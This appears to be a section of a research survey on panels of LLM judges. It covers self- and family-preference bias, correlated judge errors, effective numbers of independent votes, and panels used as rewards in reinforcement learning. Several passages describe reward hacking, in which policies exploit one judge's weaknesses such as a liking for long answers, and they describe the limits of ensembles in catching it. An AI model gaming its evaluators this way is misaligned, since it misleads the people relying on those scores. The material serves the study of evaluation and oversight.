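For prompt optimisation, Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, ran the same search twice with different judges. The aim was a prompt that makes a model consider more of the people affected by an ethical dilemma and admit more uncertainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers in both searches. It also judged them in one, while Grok 4.1 Fast judged them in the other. Cooper and Velásquez then had both judges count the affected parties in new answers by Haiku:

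| Prompt tuned with | Count by Haiku | Count by Grok | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku as judge | 6.22 | 5.42 | 0.80 |
| Grok as judge | 6.57 | 6.11 | 0.46 |

The prompt tuned with Grok produced shorter answers and did better even when Haiku did the counting. Cooper and Velásquez suggest that a judge from the same family reads the criteria generously and that the optimiser learns this reading from it. They recommend choosing a judge from another developer.

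The result is suggestive, but each prompt came from a single search. The first search used the same model as author and judge, so it tested self-preference more than family preference. Grok also served as one of the two final judges. The prompt tuned with Grok set a minimum of six affected parties and the other a minimum of five, which is a simpler explanation for the higher counts.

A less accurate judge from another family can also accept more of a model's wrong programs than the model itself does. Zhou tested several judges on wrong programs written by a small Qwen3 model before any training against a judge. The small model accepted 45% of its own wrong programs. A Gemma judge with 12 billion parameters accepted 60%, while a larger Qwen3 judge accepted 26%.

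## What a panel of judges can and cannot correct

If one judge favours its own family, an obvious remedy is to combine the verdicts of several judges from different families. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for such panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Their panel had three small models: Command R from Cohere, where the researchers worked, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. They compared it with GPT-4, the usual single judge at the time, on six datasets. In the question-answering tests, each judge received the reference answer and replied "correct" or "incorrect", and the majority decided. The table shows agreement with human graders on three of the datasets, measured by Cohen's kappa.

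| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the last three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel's scores also correlated more closely with the chatbot rankings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. The correlation was 0.917 for the panel and 0.817 for GPT-4. At the prices of the time, running all three judges cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo.

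Using a panel also reduced bias. On one set of multi-step questions, the models that also served as judges graded themselves more generously than any other judge did. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second among the chatbots, although users had ranked it fourth. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge assigned to the models with the accuracy according to people. The panel's deviations had the smallest spread, with a standard deviation of 2.2, against 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

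However, the panel beat its own best member by only 0.014 and 0.004 on the first two datasets, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for replacing an expensive judge with three cheap ones than for combining judges to make them much more accurate. Still, a developer rarely knows in advance which judge is best, and the panel came first or second every time.

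### Diluting, balancing or excluding a related judge

Suppose one of four judges belongs to candidate A's family and gives A's answers 6 points out of 100 more than they deserve, which is close to the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured. Taking the panel's mean reduces this bonus to 1.5 points, which can still decide between two similar candidates.

Balancing the panel can remove more of the bonus. If candidate B's family also has a judge on the panel, and that judge gives B the same bonus, the two bonuses cancel when A competes with B. Unequal bonuses cancel only partly. If A's bonus is 8 points and B's is 3, A keeps an advantage of (8 − 3)/4 = 1.25 points. A candidate without a relative on the panel is at a disadvantage against those that have one. Verga and colleagues' panel included relatives of the Command R, Claude and GPT candidates, but no relatives of the Mistral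 models they tested.

A third option is to exclude every judge related to either candidate, which removes the bonus. But different panels then judge different pairs of candidates, so differences in the judges' skill and habits affect the ranking. The excluded judge may also have been the most accurate. Awuni and colleagues recommend that no candidate's family dominate the panel, and that developers report how results change with the panel's composition. In their data, a judge's other faults could matter more than its family. A Qwen judge on its own disagreed with the balanced panel on 22.1% of comparisons, and a Gemma judge, which had a strong position bias, disagreed on 58.3%.

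### Mean, vote and minimum

How a panel combines its scores determines which mistakes it can correct. In this invented example, three judges score answers from 0 to 1, and a majority vote accepts an answer if at least two scores are above 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Majority | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, but one judge is related to its author | 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.53 | Reject | 0.3 |
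| Good, but one judge doubts the subject | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.63 | Accept | 0.2 |
| Wrong, but written in a style all three like | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.83 | Accept | 0.8 |

All three rules rank the wrong answer highest, but they differ on the other two. The majority gets both right. The mean ranks them correctly but puts both above 0.5. The minimum protects best against a single generous judge, because an optimiser has to satisfy all three judges, but it also lets one mistaken judge veto a good answer. Here it ranks the good answer below the weak one.

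A vote ignores the strength of each judge's preference, so more answers end up tied and GRPO has less to learn from. It also dilutes bias less than a mean does when the candidates are close. If two neutral judges each prefer A half the time and a related judge prefers A 60% of the time, A wins the vote with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55. Half of the related judge's extra 10 points remains because its vote decides the result whenever the other two disagree.

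The strictest voting rule is unanimity. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies this rule for database queries written by language models, and runs the queries to check which are right. If each of three judges accepts 20% of wrong queries and 90% of correct ones, and their errors are independent, a unanimous panel accepts only 0.8% of the wrong queries. It also rejects 27% of the correct ones. But if half of the wrong queries each judge accepts are accepted by every judge, the panel accepts at least 10% of wrong queries, however many judges it has.

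### The part of the error that averaging leaves

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a panel helps when an optimiser picks the best of K candidates. They write judge *j*'s score for an answer as

score_j = q + b_j + e_j

where *q* is the answer's true quality, *b_j* is the judge's general leniency on that question, and *e_j* is an error that varies from answer to answer. Leniency doesn't affect which candidate wins. The error *e_j* does, and it has two parts. The shared part, *c*, is the same for every judge, such as a general liking for confident summaries. The individual part, *u_j*, belongs to one judge, such as a liking for bullet points that the others lack.

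The panel's mean score has an error of *c* plus the average of the individual parts. Averaging shrinks the individual parts, because one judge's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, but it leaves *c* untouched. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the shared part has variance ρσ² and each individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². For J judges, this gives

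variance of the mean error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The same variance would result from averaging a smaller number of fully independent judges, called the effective number:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this number above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

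As with a single judge, the winner tends to be a candidate that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from general leniency, the panel overstates the winner's quality by at most √(2v log K) in expectation, where K is the number of candidates, *v* is the variance of the judges' mean error, and log is the natural logarithm. The table applies this bound to 16 candidates, assuming each judge's error has a variance of 1.

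| Panel | v | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| Five judges with error correlation 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.94 |
| Unlimited judges with error correlation 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.82 |
| Five independent judges | 0.20 | 1.05 |

The five correlated judges lower the bound by 18%, while five independent judges would lower it by 55%. Searching more candidates can cancel this reduction. With 59 candidates instead of 16, the bound for the five correlated judges rises back to 2.35, the same as for one judge with 16 candidates.

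These figures are upper limits, and they hold only under two conditions. Very large errors must be no more common than in a normal distribution with the same variance, and the judges' errors on the candidates must behave as they did when they were measured. The second condition can hold when the optimiser picks from a fixed model's answers, but it may not hold in reinforcement learning, because the policy's answers change during training.

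### How much judges' errors overlap

The benefit of a panel thus depends largely on ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured ρ on four datasets for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the datasets ask how two short texts relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and have labels from 100 people per item. The fourth, RewardBench, contains pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if the same judges made their mistakes independently.

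| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel (% correct) | Best single judge (%) | Panel if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

Nine judges provided about two independent votes, and the best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset. This comparison favours the single judge, since identifying it requires the correct labels. But weighting the votes by each judge's known accuracy also uses those labels, and it barely helped. The best stable method Kohli tried closed only 11% of the gap between the actual panel and a panel of independent judges.

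Choosing judges from different developers did not make their errors independent. On MNLI, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

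Some of this overlap comes from ambiguous items, on which judges may agree with each other and with many people, but not with the majority label. Ambiguity can't explain all of it, because the effective number rose only to 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Samples of ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

Kohli cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that on some benchmarks models agreed in their wrong answers 60% of the time. According to Awuni and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favour models that behave like them. If similar behaviour matters more than a shared developer, a panel balanced by model family may still be biased.

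Adding judges doesn't help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same three datasets of short texts and again found about two effective votes (1.97 to 2.23). Changing which judges sat on the panel helped more. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two, which raised a measure of the diversity of the judges' errors by 25 to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate but largely duplicated one another, while the replacements ranked 15th or lower in accuracy. Developers can find such replacements only for tasks on which they already have some human labels.

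### Why agreement is weak evidence

Without trusted answers, a developer might look at how often the judges disagree, and trust the cases where they don't. In Afrin and Shihab's model, disagreement depends only on the individual parts of the errors, once differences in leniency are removed. Its expected size, measured as the variance of the judges' scores around their mean, is

σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

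This gives 0.32 for the five judges with correlation 0.6 and 0.80 for five independent ones, so the correlated panel shows closer agreement even though it offers less protection.

No analysis of the scores alone can separate true quality from an error that all the judges share. Suppose that all five judges give a long answer 8 points and a short one 6. The long answer may really be better by 2 points, or the answers may be equally good and every judge may add 2 points for length. Both explanations produce the same scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, moving any amount from the shared error to the true quality leaves every score unchanged. Telling the two explanations apart requires information from outside the panel, such as a test that the long answer fails, or assumptions about how the errors arise.

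Judges can agree and still be wrong. In Kohli's MNLI data, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 graded diagnoses by ten models. The three judges agreed so closely that taking the median instead of the mean offered no clear advantage, yet they were consistently stricter than medical experts. The researchers found this by comparing the panel's scores with 300 expert scores, which they also used to calibrate the panel. Uniform strictness does not change the ranking, but the doubt about capitals of former states that most of Yue and Vance's five judges shared does.

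A stronger language model is a risky substitute for a test when measuring judges' errors. Any bias it shares with the panel disappears from the measured errors, while each unrelated mistake it makes shifts all the judges' measured errors together and so looks like an error they share. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the mean error had a true variance of 0.625, but estimates made against one noisy reference were as high as 1.63. Using two references with independent mistakes brought the estimate back to 0.62.

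Such references are hard to find for open-ended work. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible references. The models' scores correlated at 0.42 on grade-school mathematics but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one model must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, and there was no answer key to show which.

### Panels under search

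Afrin and Shihab also tested panels of real evaluators, drawn from five trained reward models in three families. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school problems, and every possible panel picked the answer it rated highest. The final comparison used 120 problems, of which 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32. The single reward model that had performed best on separate problems picked a correct answer for 9 problems. Choosing by the mean score of all five models gave a correct answer for 12, and choosing by either the minimum score or a mean weighted to reduce correlated errors did so for 13. None of these differences is statistically clear.

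The full panel picked correctly more often than the single reward models did on average, by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the quality of its picks considerably less. So the panel reduced overstatement more reliably than it improved the picks, and it still missed most of the problems it could have solved.

An earlier experiment in the same paper, which used a separate reward model as the reference for quality, showed a similar pattern. Going from one evaluator to four, drawn from three model families, cut the overstatement by 33% for one answering model and 46% for another. The quality lost compared with the best available answer fell by only 10% and 16%. The four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, though noise in the reward model may have lowered that estimate. The experiment also tested only one combination of evaluators at each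 panel size, so part of the change may come from which evaluators were added rather than how many.

Researchers had reached a similar conclusion about reward models before panels of LLM judges became common. Afrin and Shihab summarise two studies that optimised against several reward models at once. Coste and colleagues found that cautious rules, such as taking the lowest score, can substantially reduce the harm from optimising too hard, especially when the preference labels used to train the reward models are noisy. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models built on separately pretrained language models gave better protection than those that differed only in their final training. Even these more diverse ensembles did not stop reward hacking, because all their members shared some flaws. The judges in a modern panel also differ in pretraining, but their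 errors still overlap.

### Panels as a training reward

Few experiments have used judges from several model families as the reward in reinforcement learning. One is *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. When a single judge supplied the reward, the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on which of five judges was used.

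They then combined two judges in several ways:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| Mean of Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.307 |
| The same, ignoring answers on which they disagree | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, ignoring answers on which they disagree | 0.364 |

The unweighted average of the two judges' ratings did worse than the better judge alone. The improvement came from filtering out disputed answers. If the two ratings differed by more than a set share of the scale, such as 30%, the system replaced the answer's reward with the group's average, which made the answer's advantage zero. For Gemini and DeepSeek, this affected about 5% of answers. Confidence weighting gave more influence to a judge that put most of its probability on a single rating, but it did not help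 without the filter.

The filter fits the theory, because when two judges disagree, at least one has made an individual error. An answer that exploits one judge's weakness no longer earns a reward if the other judge notices. The filter can't catch errors that both judges share. DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, the pair behind the best result, both seem to favour long answers. Training with either alone raised the average length from 1,610 characters, to 4,260 with DeepSeek and 3,869 with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, a simple length penalty kept the policy's answers to 1,815 characters and raised its score on a sample of the benchmark from 0.296 to 0.314. That test cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, which favours short ones, but it suggests that correcting a known bias directly can work as well as adding judges.

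GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the score of 0.364 comes from one of the judges that supplied the reward. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, is a better check. Models trained with the best panel answered 41.2% correctly, averaged over five training runs, compared with 40.6% for models trained with the best single judge. A gain of 0.6 percentage points on about 100 test questions is too small to establish that the panel helped.

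A panel also multiplies the cost of judging, which matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation. With five judges, a single run in Yue and Vance's experiments could require 153,600 verdicts instead of 30,720. Verga and colleagues saved money by replacing an expensive model with cheap ones, but a panel saves nothing when the alternative is one cheap judge.

A panel can also check a policy that learned from a different judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with one judge and a list of criteria, then had three frontier models from different families assess the results. Stronger training judges reduced the number of criteria that only the training judge considered met, but some remained. In an experiment of this kind on medical questions, Gupta and Joshi report that the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew from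 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

However, judges that assessed the answers without the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The criteria had left out important faults, and every judge that relied on them missed those faults. A shared error can therefore come from the instructions as well as from the models. Adding model families to the panel will not remove an error that comes from the instructions, but giving some judges different criteria, or none, might.

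Agreement is safest to use in training when something else confirms it. *JURY-RL* (2026) deals with the kind of reward that Shafayat and colleagues tested, a majority vote among the policy's own answers. If seven of eight answers agree, each of the seven gets an advantage of only about +0.4, while the eighth gets −2.6. If the eighth answer is the correct one, training strongly discourages it. *JURY-RL* therefore uses the vote only to propose an answer, and rewards that answer only if a formal proof confirms it. When no proof succeeds, the method slightly discourages the majority answer without ruling out the others, so an error shared by all the answers earns no reward.
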